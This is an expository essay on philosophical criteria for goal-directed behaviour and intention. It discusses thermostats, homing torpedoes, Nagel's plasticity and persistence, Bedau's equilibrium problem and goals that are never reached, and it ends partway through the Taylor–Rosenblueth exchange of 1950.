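# Criteria for goal-directed behaviour and intent: flexibility, means to an end, and the possibility of failure

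## What do "goal", "goal-directed" and "intent" mean?

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that happens for the sake of some outcome, which is its goal. People apply the term to a traveller on the way to a station, a falcon hunting a pigeon, a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched and, more hesitantly, a thermostat. Intent, which philosophers usually call intention, is narrower. An agent has an intention when it aims at an outcome or has settled on an action, and hardly anyone would say that a thermostat has intentions.

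Teleology, from the Greek *telos*, "end", is the study of ends and goals, and dates back at least to Plato and Aristotle. According to Tugby's *Teleology*, goals, functions and purposes all involve a relation of means to end, and a goal-directed system acts in order to bring something about. Writers disagree about what makes a thing goal-directed. Some look for flexibility, meaning the ability to reach the same outcome by different routes or to get past obstacles. Others require the thing to do one thing in order to bring about another, to be capable of failing, or to have set the goal for itself. Two further questions about intention are whether it needs intermediate steps and whether an agent can intend something at which it could not fail.

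### Tendency, purpose and intention

The weakest claim linking a behaviour to an end state is that the behaviour tends toward it. A cup of hot coffee cools to room temperature however hot it was at the start, but this does not show that the cooling has a purpose.

It is a stronger claim that behaviour happens for the sake of the end state, as when Tugby writes of bees that huddle together for the sake of keeping warm. The philosophers Charles Taylor and Larry Wright offered an influential analysis of those words. As Koons (1998) sets it out, a state B occurs for the sake of a state G just in case:

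- B tends to bring about G, and
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The coffee meets the tendency condition, since cooling does bring it to room temperature, but it fails the "because" condition. Coffee cools because heat flows from warmer things to cooler ones, and the final temperature plays no part in the explanation. Bees do meet the "because" condition, at least on a Darwinian reading, since they huddle because huddling kept earlier bees warm and alive.

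That "because" has worried many people, as the warmth comes after the huddling and a cause should not come after its effect. Tugby thinks this worry is a misunderstanding, since explanations of this kind do not require the later outcome to occur. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, so an explanation that cites this function must be about what the knife is like now.

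The strongest claim is that an agent intends the end state. Tugby notes that scientists who use phrases such as "in order to" do not imply that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent, so bees may huddle for the sake of warmth without any bee intending anything. People also cause many things they do not intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* recounts the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and so alerts a burglar he does not know is there. The man flips the switch and lights the room intentionally, but he alerts the burglar unintentionally.

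Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, introduced the subject under three headings: the expression of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. Suppose that in March a traveller intends to go to Vienna in June. In May she buys a ticket intentionally, rather than by pressing the wrong button on the machine, and she buys it with the intention of going to Vienna. In March she may have taken no step toward going. Davidson called such cases pure intending, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes how they led him to give up his early view that talk of intention merely redescribes what someone is doing. An intention can therefore apparently exist before there is any behaviour to observe.

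### Two uses of "goal-directed"

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) distinguishes two established technical uses of the phrase "goal-directed".

Biologists and philosophers writing mostly between the 1950s and the 1970s used "goal-directed" broadly. They wanted a scientifically respectable way to talk about the apparent purposefulness of living things. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr counted as goal-directed a bacterium's movement toward more oxygen, a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched, and even meiosis, the cell division that produces germ cells. The philosopher Ernest Nagel included the regulation of water in human blood. By these standards, an insect that flies toward a light is also goal-directed.

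Researchers who study animal cognition use a stricter criterion. For them, a goal-directed animal acts from a mental representation of its goal, meaning something like a desire for an outcome together with something like a belief about how to get it. They don't call an insect's flight toward light goal-directed, because they regard it as hardwired instinct. A rat's escape from an intricate maze may qualify, since it seems to require memory, learning and inference.

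The two groups could agree on every fact about insects. Mayr, for example, used a separate term, "purposive behavior", for what an animal does when it has a mental representation of a goal and acts to attain it. He thought such behaviour was common among mammals and birds, and he treated it as one kind of goal-directed behaviour. The narrow usage is now more common in published articles, judging by Okasha's search of the Web of Science database. Of 14,105 articles published between 1900 and 2021 with "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords, only 198 appeared in biology journals, and the largest share came from neuroscience and psychology.

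Neither usage amounts to intention in the full sense. The broad one refers to behaviour for the sake of an end state and doesn't require a mind. The narrow one does require a mind, but a rat could want food and represent the lever as a way to get it without having anything like the traveller's settled plan for June.

### One cycle of a thermostat

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from engineering and can be explained with a household thermostat that switches the heating on when the room falls below 19 °C and off when it rises above 21 °C. In older models, the sensor is a bimetallic strip, made of two layers of different metals. The metals expand by different amounts, so the strip bends one way as the air warms and the other way as it cools. This bending opens or closes an electrical contact that controls the boiler.

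On a winter evening the room is at 20 °C with the heating off, and heat leaks out through the walls. When the temperature falls just below 19 °C, the strip closes the contact and the boiler lights. The room keeps cooling for some minutes, until the radiators are hot enough to warm it. The boiler then stays on until the temperature rises above 21 °C and the contact opens. The radiators stay hot for a while, so the room may warm by a few tenths of a degree more before it starts to cool again. At 20 °C, then, the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room crossed last. Without the gap between the limits, the boiler would switch on and off far more often.

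If the thermostat has a goal at all, the end, or goal state, is a room at about 20 °C. Engineers call this temperature the set point. Burning gas is the means, which involves several steps: the contact closes, which lights the boiler, which heats the radiators, which heat the air. An obstacle is anything that would keep the room from the goal state. If someone opens a window, the room cools to 19 °C sooner and the boiler burns for longer each time. On a cold enough night, the boiler burns without a break and the room still never reaches 21 °C.

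The heating system works by negative feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), defined this as the control of behaviour by the margin of error between where an object stands and a relatively specific goal. The system has feedback because its heat changes the temperature at its own sensor. The feedback is negative because the response opposes the error, turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. If an electrician wired the contact backwards, the heating would come on above 21 °C and go off below 19 °C. The feedback would then be positive, because a warm room would get hotter and a cold one colder.

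Some movements aimed at a target are not guided by feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a snake striking at a frog, which moves so fast that nothing it sees after the strike begins could alter its course. Feedback does not guarantee success either. Rosenblueth and colleagues also describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, corrects too hard, overshoots further the other way and finally misses. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

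Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. Mayr likewise spoke of an endpoint that stops the process once it is reached. Both descriptions suit a machine that hits its target or a salmon that arrives in its stream, but a thermostat maintains a temperature indefinitely and has no such endpoint.

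### Goals and functions

Asking what something's goal is differs from asking what it is for, although the answers are often the same. If a bird's dance has the goal of attracting mates, that is presumably also its function. One sign of the difference is that the questions apply to different things. Okasha notes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Within the thermostat, the strip has the function of gauging temperature, while the goal, if there is one, belongs to the whole system.

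When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. Wright's example, from 1973, was freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. He wrote that the goal of this movement is to keep the intensity of the light around them roughly constant, and that experiments with artificial light can establish this. He thought its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. If the plankton follow a lamp when the oxygen has not changed, they are tracking light rather than oxygen.

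Okasha accepts the distinction between goal and function but corrects the biology. Light is the main cue to which the plankton respond, but oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit. The leading hypothesis is that the daily migration keeps them away from predators. Okasha also accepts only part of Wright's conclusion that a function might be either a natural accompaniment of the goal or a further consequence of it. The plankton show that it can be an accompaniment, because safety from predators goes along with a certain level of light, though the light does not produce the safety. But if a behaviour leads to its goal and the goal leads to some benefit, natural selection favours reaching the goal as well, because that is how the benefit comes about. A biologist can then call the goal the function. Which link in such a chain counts as "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

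An artefact can serve someone's purpose without having a goal of its own. A clock's designer wanted it to tell the time, but Rosenblueth and colleagues observe that its movement is not directed toward any final condition. Someone can use a gun for a definite purpose or fire it at random.

### What makes it true, and how anyone can tell

Nagel had an objection to Mayr that brings out one more distinction. In Mayr's view a process is goal-directed when an evolved program guides it, by which he meant chiefly instructions in DNA. Nagel replied that nobody observes this program. People watch a salmon swim upstream and judge that it has a goal, so the judgement must rest on something else, and he went looking for a definition in terms of behaviour. Okasha finds this uncompelling, and he is surely right. What makes something goal-directed is one question and how we can tell is another. A doctor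 may recognise measles by the rash, but measles is an infection with a virus, and other things cause similar rashes. (Okasha thinks that Mayr's theory fails anyway, because genes respond too much to their surroundings to be a fixed set of instructions.)

A behavioural test can be useful for detecting goals and still be wrong as an account of what it is to have a goal. *Portia*, a genus of hunting spider, makes detours around obstacles to reach its prey. The spider appears to scan the ground before it sets off, and it carries on after the prey has gone out of sight, which looks like planning. According to experiments that Okasha reports, however, it follows a rule of thumb, choosing its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision. The detour was good evidence for a plan even though the spider had none.

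Some of these attributions may not be true. Okasha takes seriously the possibility that people project goals onto processes that only remind them of deliberate action, and he adds that talking this way may be useful to a biologist even when it is not literally correct.

### The cases

A few simple cases are enough to test the competing criteria. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls about and comes to rest at the bottom. A thermostat keeps a room between two temperatures. A homing torpedo, an example used by Rosenblueth and colleagues, steers by signals from its target ship and changes course when the ship does. A cat crouches at a mousehole that may be empty. A rat presses a lever that has delivered food, although an experimenter has since made that food unattractive to it.

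The other two cases are human. In one, a person raises a hand without doing anything else first in order to raise it. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar example famous by asking, in a question quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what more there is to raising an arm than the arm going up. In the other, a traveller in March intends to be in Vienna in June and knows which trains she will take, but has not yet bought a ticket.

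## Is it enough to reach the same end by different routes and past obstacles?

Many writers have treated flexibility as the mark of goal-directed behaviour. Part of the appeal is that an observer can judge a falcon, a torpedo and a traveller by what they do, without first deciding whether any of them has a mind.

### Fixed ends and varying means

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James contrasted iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers it, they press against the card and stay there, although there is a way round the edge. When a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to her. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped when an upturned jar of water blocks their way to the surface, and a frog, which swims back down and escapes under the rim. *Psychological Perspectives on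 Behavior*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, treats this contrast as central to James's view that living things keep to an end and vary the means.

James offered the contrast as a test for mind rather than for goals in general, and physiologists of his day were already applying it to headless frogs. If an experimenter puts acid on such a frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists inferred that the spinal cord itself acts for a purpose. James reported their reasoning without endorsing it. The case is a reason for caution in applying the test, since the frog changes its means even though it has no brain.

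Psychologists later tested for flexibility in the laboratory. In an experiment by D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, rats learned to swim through a maze to a box of food. The experimenters then added a raised floor so that the rats had to wade. Wading feels different from swimming and takes different movements, so rats that had learned only a chain of movements would have had to learn the maze again. After a single run, Macfarlane's rats did as well as before. *The Things We Do* concludes that they had learned where the food was and how to get there. This conclusion depends on how quickly the rats transferred what they had learned to movements they had never used in the maze, and not only on their reaching the same box in two ways.

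### Russell's marks of directive activity

The fullest catalogue of flexible behaviour comes from E. S. Russell, a Scottish marine biologist who thought that all living activity is directed toward ends, mostly without consciousness. Russell (2018), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, an abridged chapter from a book of 1945, gives five marks of such activity:

- Action stops when the organism reaches the goal.
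- Until then, action usually continues.
- If one method fails, the organism may try others, or make more use of those that remain.
- The organism can reach the same goal from different beginnings and in different ways, so the end varies less than the method.
- Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

One of his illustrations of the first mark is an experiment on rabbits' blood. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells until it has the normal number. If it receives extra blood, it destroys the surplus. But if an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly replaces the blood, the rabbit does neither. Its body evidently responds to the number of cells, not to the bleeding. The example also shows how a process that maintains a level indefinitely can have a kind of endpoint, because each correction stops once the level is back to normal.

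Continuing and trying something new are different abilities, and some of Russell's animals have only the first. A pair of sparrows built a nest in the roof gutter of his house and rebuilt it in the same gutter each time someone cleared it away. A flicker, a North American woodpecker that normally lays between five and nine eggs, laid 71 eggs in 73 days while someone removed one each day and left one in the nest. *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives in a tube, can try several responses. When an experimenter directs a stream of fine particles at it, it bends away. If the particles keep coming, it briefly reverses the beating of its cilia, the hairs that draw water toward it, and then contracts into the tube. Finally, it breaks loose and swims off to make a new tube elsewhere. The order of these responses can vary. Russell thought that something like practical judgement was involved,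 but that is a strong claim to base on four kinds of response in a single-celled animal.

Some striking cases involve no behaviour in the ordinary sense. A wound closes as the tissue under it contracts and skin cells spread over it. Russell quotes the surgeon Alexis Carrel, who reported that if one of these processes fails, the other speeds up and the wound heals on the same schedule. A newt that loses the lens of its eye grows another from the upper edge of the iris, which plays no role in forming the lens in an embryo. Such flexibility has limits. A dung beetle without its middle and hind legs still rolls its ball, using the stumps and the end of its abdomen, but one without its front legs is helpless.

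Near the end of the chapter, Russell concedes that a stone rolls downhill until it reaches the bottom, and that a physical system may settle into the same stable equilibrium from different starting points. Coming to a definite end therefore does not distinguish living activity, and neither, it seems, does reaching that end from different beginnings. He relies instead on active persistence, the use of alternative means and success in the face of difficulties, and he says that living activity contains an element of "effort or striving".

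If striving just means persisting and switching methods, Russell needs to explain why a stone that rolls round a boulder and continues downhill is not striving. If it means something more, we can't observe it in a healing wound, and he gives no way of telling whether it is there.

### Plasticity and persistence

Other writers tried to say in purely physical terms, without appealing to striving, what makes a system goal-directed. They include Gerd Sommerhoff in *Analytical Biology* (1950), R. B. Braithwaite in *Scientific Explanation* (1953) and Ernest Nagel in works of 1961 and 1977. Okasha reports that Sommerhoff wanted an account that would apply to people, organisms without intentions and machines. Nagel called this kind of account the system-property view because it locates goal-directedness in how a system's parts are organised.

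Braithwaite tied goal-directedness to the range of circumstances in which a system would still reach its goal. Sommerhoff's central notion was directive correlation. A system's response is directively correlated with its surroundings if, in different surroundings, the system would have responded differently in a way that still produced the same result. For example, if a target ship had turned to port, a homing torpedo would have turned to port as well and still hit it.

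Nagel's two definitions became the standard ones. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, reports them roughly as follows:

- A system's behaviour is plastic with respect to a state G if the system can reach G by alternative paths or from different starting positions.
- A system's behaviour is persistent with respect to G if the system can, within limits, adjust to internal or external changes that threaten to prevent G.

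Both definitions concern what a system can do, so a thermostat could meet them even in a room that nothing ever disturbs. The phrase "within limits" is needed because every real system fails under enough strain, as the beetle does without its front legs.

Nagel's main example was mammalian blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. In his simplified version, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. After a long drink the proportion of water rises, so the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release it more slowly. After heavy sweating the proportion falls and both rates change the other way. The behaviour is plastic because the blood can return to 90 per cent from above or below. It is persistent because the rates change to offset each disturbance, unless the disturbance is too large or an organ fails.

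The definitions also exclude some behaviour, such as the knee-jerk reflex, in which a tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) reports that Nagel used this reflex as a counterexample to Mayr's program view. The reflex is as programmed as anything in the body, but Nagel did not count it as goal-directed because it lacks persistence.

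### The classification of 1943

The founders of cybernetics had approached the question from engineering before Nagel wrote. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor. A shell takes time to reach an aeroplane, so the device had to calculate from tracking data where the aeroplane would be when the shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and an intended one.

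Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour very broadly, as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and then narrowed it in four steps. They first separated active from passive behaviour. An object behaves actively when it supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the energy that carries the bird stays in the surrounding air. They then divided active behaviour into purposeful and random, according to whether an observer may interpret it as directed toward a goal. They next divided purposeful behaviour by whether it has feedback, meaning that signals from the goal alter the behaviour while it is under way.

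In the last step, Rosenblueth and colleagues separate predictive from non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba does not predict, because it only follows the source that attracts it. Neither does a bloodhound on a trail, because it can smell how far away the quarry is but not where it is heading. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, which they call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a bow requires prediction of a still higher order.

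The second step matters most for goals, and many people would find its sorting of machines natural. A roulette wheel fails because it is designed to be random. The clock and the gun also fail, because the purposes they serve belong to their makers and users. The homing torpedo passes because its own mechanism directs it to the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines intrinsically purposeful.

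"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague, but argues that purpose in voluntary action is a physiological fact. When a man decides to lift a glass of water to his mouth, he selects the purpose, and the particular muscle contractions follow automatically. This may be true of the man, but it does not help to classify a torpedo, which makes no voluntary decisions, so for machines the paper relies on feedback instead.

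The paper states that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because reaching a goal takes some signals from the goal at some time. Yet the same paragraph describes purposeful behaviour without feedback, and its examples include the snake's strike, which nothing can correct once it has begun. The two claims can be reconciled if "at some time" includes the time before the movement. The snake sees the frog before it strikes, so signals from the goal have directed its behaviour, though not during the strike itself.

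This reading conflicts with Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of negative feedback as control by the present margin of error, since a glimpse of the target beforehand provides no such control. It also fails for another of their examples, a machine that is insensitive to light but that someone has set to run into a luminous object, because no signal from the object ever reaches the machine. If the machine is purposeful because a person aimed it, then so is a gun on a fixed mount. Mayr, as Okasha reports, held the more modest view that feedback improves the precision of a goal-directed process but is not what makes it goal-directed, and the snake example supports this view.

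The strike also shows that behaviour can be plastic without being persistent. A snake's striking is plastic because it can hit frogs in many different positions, but the snake cannot adjust a strike once it has started. The hunt as a whole might still count as persistent if the snake strikes again after a miss. Whether behaviour counts as persistent then depends on how long a stretch of it the observer considers.

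### The equilibrium problem

James chose inanimate examples that get stuck, but many inanimate things don't. A marble in a bowl can reach the bottom from any point on the side and by many paths, so its behaviour is plastic with respect to being at the bottom. If someone flicks it up the side, it rolls back, and the further up it goes, the harder gravity pulls it back along the slope, at least in an ordinary round bowl. Its behaviour is therefore also persistent. A pendulum repeatedly disturbed by gusts of wind meets both criteria too.

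Bedau calls the problem of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. For small disturbances, the force that returns the marble is roughly proportional to its distance from the bottom. An engineer might design a heater whose output is proportional to the difference between the room temperature and the set point. The two rules have the same mathematical form, so it is hard to see how the heater could meet the definitions if the marble does not.

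One response is to accept that marbles have goals. Nagel refused, because the term would then apply to almost every process and no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that defective systems would have the wrong goals. If diseased kidneys reliably held the blood at some harmful level, the definitions would make that level their goal, and nobody could say they were failing to reach the right one.

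*Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) applies its theory of goal-directedness to purely physical systems as well as organisms. Opinions about clear cases have also changed. Suppes quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel recalls that before Newton, people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they thought each had a natural place. Nagel left open whether the distinction between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis. Theorists still disagree about ordinary machines. Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude the clock, while Mayr, according to Okasha, wanted to include it. These disagreements are a reason to be careful with intuitions about borderline cases, but a much weaker reason to say that the marble wants or seeks anything. Anyone who says it does still has to explain how it differs from a falcon.

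Another response is that goals depend on human interest, so the blood has a goal and the marble has none because people care about blood. Bedau has three objections. On this view, there would have been no goal-directed systems before there were people. Undiscovered species presumably have goals, though nobody takes an interest in them. And caring very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl does not give the marble a goal.

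The 1943 classification excludes the marble more simply, by counting it as passive because it supplies none of its own energy. But a pendulum with a battery-powered magnet beneath it has a power supply, and it is no better a candidate for having a goal than the marble. The energy requirement also excludes a gull that soars back to its nest on a rising wind, though reaching the nest is a clear example of a goal.

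### Nagel's extra condition

Nagel's solution was to add a requirement from Sommerhoff, sometimes called orthogonality. The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, so that, within limits, the value of one at any given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. On this view, a simple physical law fixes how gravity acts on a marble at each point in a bowl, but no such law fixes how fast the kidneys must work when the blood contains a given amount of water. Suppes notes that Nagel accepted that independence is judged relative to the known laws of nature.

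Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent, so Bedau works through six versions of the condition, labelled S1 to S6.

S1 requires at least two independent variables to govern the system's behaviour. This excludes an ideal pendulum, but not one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature, because nobody could calculate the temperature from the strength of gravity. A pendulum hanging from a balloon also meets S1, since air pressure changes the balloon's altitude and therefore the pull of gravity on the bob. Neither addition gives the pendulum a goal. The same problem arises with ordinary systems, since air resistance and small changes in length affect almost every real pendulum, and a bowl holding a marble may be floating on a pond.

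The temperature and air pressure in those examples do not help bring the bob back, so S2 requires at least two independent restoring forces. The blood has two restoring processes, one in the kidneys and one in the muscles, while the rubber-band and balloon pendulums have only gravity. Bedau replies with a steel bob that swings above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism independently pull it back to the lowest point. This pendulum meets S2 but still has no goal.

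Gravity and the magnet do not work together in any interesting sense, so S3 requires restoring variables that are independent but coordinated. This condition wrongly excludes Nagel's example, in which the kidneys and muscles both respond to the water in the blood but not to each other. They are no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet. Bedau says that some complex equilibrium systems satisfy S3, so it also includes cases that it should exclude.

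S4 requires that the forces disturbing a system be independent of those restoring it. This excludes every pendulum considered so far, since the force that returns the bob depends on how far it has been pushed. But it also excludes the blood. A persistent system is one in which restoring forces come to match disturbing ones, so a system that met S4 could hardly be persistent. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield raised this kind of objection to Nagel.

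Nagel answered with a qualification, which Bedau states as S5, that disturbance and restoration must be independent of each other except for the balance that the system itself brings about. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread and reduce the supply of steam, and as it slows, they drop and increase it. If a mechanic disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because the balance comes from the way someone has put the parts together.

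Bedau replies that once the bowl is broken, nothing returns the marble to where it was. The balance between disturbing and restoring forces depended on the bowl's shape, just as the engine's steady speed depended on the linkage. The parallel goes further than he takes it. A governor connected backwards would make a fast engine go faster, and a marble on top of an upside-down bowl rolls further away after the slightest push. In both cases the laws of nature stay the same, but the arrangement determines whether a disturbance shrinks or grows. S5 therefore gives no reason to treat the marble and the engine differently.

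S6, which Bedau draws from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between disturbance and restoration not be simple and direct. To show that complexity is not enough, Bedau describes a machine that has very indirect causal connections but no goal. A steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and the whole apparatus hangs from the bob of a second pendulum. A distant waterfall powers the magnet. The temperature, and so the length of the rubber band, depends on the number of vehicles crossing the Golden Gate Bridge.

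This shows that complexity alone is not enough. It is less clear that Bedau has ruled out every condition on how a system works, because the traffic on the bridge has nothing to do with where the bob is. Suppose someone adds a sensor that registers how far the bob has moved from its lowest point, and a motor that uses this signal to push it back. The device now works much like a thermostat, and it is no longer obvious that it lacks a goal. Bedau holds that accounts based on internal features such as feedback meet the same objections, and he refers to a general argument in another paper against any condition of this type. The failure of the six attempts shows that plasticity and persistence are not enough, even with added variables or complications, but it does not by itself show that every further attempt must fail.

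### Is benefit what the marble lacks?

Bedau argues that the marble's behaviour is not goal-directed because rolling to the bottom of a bowl does no good to anything. By contrast, a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and an engine's governor benefits the people who use the engine.

Bedau supports this by keeping the marble and bowl the same and changing what depends on them. In one example, an animal's organ of balance consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and the marble's position helps the animal stay upright. In another, people put a marble in a bowl on a table to find out how steady the table is. In both cases the marble moves as before, but its movement now has a function and belongs to a system with a goal. The larger system adds complexity as well as benefit, but Bedau argues that complexity alone is not enough for a goal. A solar system with many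 moons and comets is also complex and can contain simple equilibrium systems, yet neither it nor any of those systems has to have a goal.

Here, something is "good for" a thing only if the thing has interests of its own, regardless of what anyone else thinks of it, and those interests are promoted or made up by that something. Water is good for a plant, which can be better or worse off, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool would vanish without it. Bedau treats benefit as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal, and he allows that a suitable person may merely have believed or intended the behaviour to be of value.

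That allowance deals with some harmful goals. A patient who drinks poison believing it is medicine expects to gain from it. A torpedo does great harm to the people on the ship it hits, but those who fired it expected to gain.

Other cases are harder for this proposal. When an insect flies into a candle flame and dies, its flight need not benefit the insect or anyone else, and no one need have believed that it would. Mayr and Nagel would say that the flight is directed toward the light. Bedau could answer that steering by light usually helps such insects, much as laying replacement eggs usually helps a flicker. But the benefit then lies in other flights, perhaps those of the insect's ancestors, which brings the proposal close to an account of what the behaviour is for. What a behaviour is for can differ from its goal, as the plankton in Wright's example showed.

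A faulty torpedo raises the same difficulty outside biology. Suppose it turns round and homes in on the ship that launched it, changing course whenever that ship does. Nobody benefits from this or intended it, since the engineers valued homing as a way to hit enemy ships. Yet it would be strange to deny that the torpedo is steering toward a target just because the target is the wrong one.

Useless goals raise another problem for the proposal that goal-directed behaviour must bring a benefit. A woman walks home without stepping on any crack in the pavement, and goes a long way round to avoid some bad paving. A defender of the proposal can say that she enjoys it, or that it relieves some small discomfort. But with enough ingenuity one can find such a benefit in nearly anything a person does, so requiring one excludes very little human behaviour. It would also be odd to have to find the benefit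 before judging whether she was trying to avoid the cracks.

Bedau's account is therefore more convincing as a description of a feature that goals in living things usually have, and that marbles usually lack, than as a requirement for every goal. His examples also leave open whose goal is involved. The marble on the table serves the people testing it, who already had a goal before they picked up the bowl.

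### People who give up

The equilibrium problem is that some things pass the test of flexibility but have no goal. Okasha raises the opposite worry, that people have goals but often fail the test. Some people pursue an aim briefly and then turn to something else. When an action fails, a person may try another means, as the test would lead us to expect, but she may also change her goal or give up. A traveller who intends in March to be in Vienna in June might find in April that the trains are full and decide to stay at home, but she still had a goal in March.

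A defender of Nagel can point to the words "within limits". The traveller would have accepted a later train or a more expensive ticket, so she was persistent up to a point, and perhaps full trains were beyond it. But a person might have a plan and still drop it at the first obstacle, however small. The defender can also reasonably say that behaviour needs to be persistent only while the person has the goal. But then we have to know when she has the goal before we can check whether she is persistent, and persistence was supposed to be the test of whether she had one.

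A system's behaviour also doesn't settle which goal it has. A salmon that keeps swimming upstream shows persistence towards moving against the current, reaching the stream where it hatched and spawning there. Okasha argues that a process's actual behaviour heavily underdetermines its goal, and that asking how it would behave in other circumstances may help but is a poor substitute for examining its internal workings. He adds that the system-property view also has difficulty accounting for goals that are never reached, as when the salmon's stream has dried up.

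Okasha suspects that theorists count human action as goal-directed because it comes from a mental representation of the goal, not because it resembles the regulation of body temperature. He suggests looking for an inner representation, not necessarily a conscious one, in the other cases too. An animal might have an internal state that represents the condition it is to reach, compare this with its present condition, and act on the difference. Okasha says that some animal behaviour works this way, but he is unsure whether physiological processes do. Nagel's example is one of the doubtful cases, since the kidneys and muscles could keep the blood at 90 per cent water without any internal representation of that figure.

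## Can a system have a goal that it never reaches?

A homing missile may follow a decoy and never reach the aeroplane it was chasing. People would still say its goal was to hit the aeroplane, since otherwise it would not have missed anything. A goal can also be impossible from the start, as in Tugby's example of scientists who search for a chemical element that does not exist. If only successful behaviour counted as goal-directed, these scientists would have no goal, and failing would be no different from not trying.

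Theories built on plasticity and persistence have trouble with goals that are never reached because their evidence comes from success. An observer sees falcons catch prey from many starting points and despite many obstacles, and concludes that catching prey is their goal. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called these "trial and success" theories. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, asks how a system that never achieves its goal differs from one that has no goal, and calls this the problem of failure. Nagel's definitions help a little, because they concern what a system can do and not only what it has done. But some systems cannot reach their goals, for different reasons.

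### A machine that overshoots

The light-chasing machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues described in 1943 misses a target it can detect. They attribute this to poor damping, which makes the feedback positive instead of negative at certain frequencies of oscillation. A simplified model shows how corrections can make an error worse. Suppose the machine turns back toward the light once a second, by *k* times its current error. The new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one, and a negative factor means the machine now points to the other side of the light.

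- With *k* = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5.
- With *k* = 1.5, the machine overshoots, but the error still shrinks, from 10 to −5 to 2.5.
- With *k* = 2.5, the error grows, from 10 to −15 to 22.5 to −33.75.

The machine turns back toward the light at every setting of *k*. It would be strange to say that an engineer who stops the wild swings by turning down *k* gives the machine a goal it did not have before. Yet when *k* is 2.5, the machine never settles on the light unless it is already pointing straight at it, so it hardly counts as plastic with respect to reaching the light.

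The machine is also a problem for Rosenblueth and colleagues, who devised it. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour under negative feedback, and they say that this machine's feedback has become positive. By their definition, its behaviour stops being teleological just when it begins to miss the light, yet they still describe the light as its goal.

### A stream that has dried up

A salmon whose home stream has dried up fails for another reason, because no path leads there however well it steers. Okasha thinks cases like this undermine any definition of goal-directedness based on feedback alone. Tugby reports an argument for the same conclusion from Nissen and the philosopher Justin Garson. If a feedback system is one that adjusts its behaviour to signals from its target, a system whose target does not exist cannot be one.

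The argument works against the 1943 phrase "signals from the goal", but that phrase suits a torpedo better than a thermostat. In a cold house, no room is at 20 °C, so there is no goal state to send a signal. The thermostat's metal strip responds to the present temperature, and the setting someone has chosen determines what the device does next. Feedback can therefore operate while the goal state does not exist. But to explain the salmon this way, we would have to find something in it that corresponds to the thermostat's setting, and the explanation would no longer rest on feedback alone.

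### Taylor and the cyberneticists

The philosopher Richard Taylor (not the Charles Taylor who analysed "for the sake of") began a dispute about the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues with *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that the paper's broad definition of behaviour would cover even a perfectly still object with others moving around it. Its definition of a goal relied on a "definite correlation" between the object and something else, but Rosenblueth and colleagues never defined "correlation". Taylor took it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, it is hard to think of anything that comes to rest without reaching a goal. One of his examples was a pendulum.

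*Philosophy of Science* published Taylor's criticism and a reply in its October 1950 issue. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to almost everything in their earlier paper. According to Tugby, they held that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and they were willing to count a magnetic compass as goal-directed, and even a roulette wheel if it was weighted. They also proposed identifying a system's goal by placing the system in different situations and seeing whether it changes its behaviour to reach the supposed goal.

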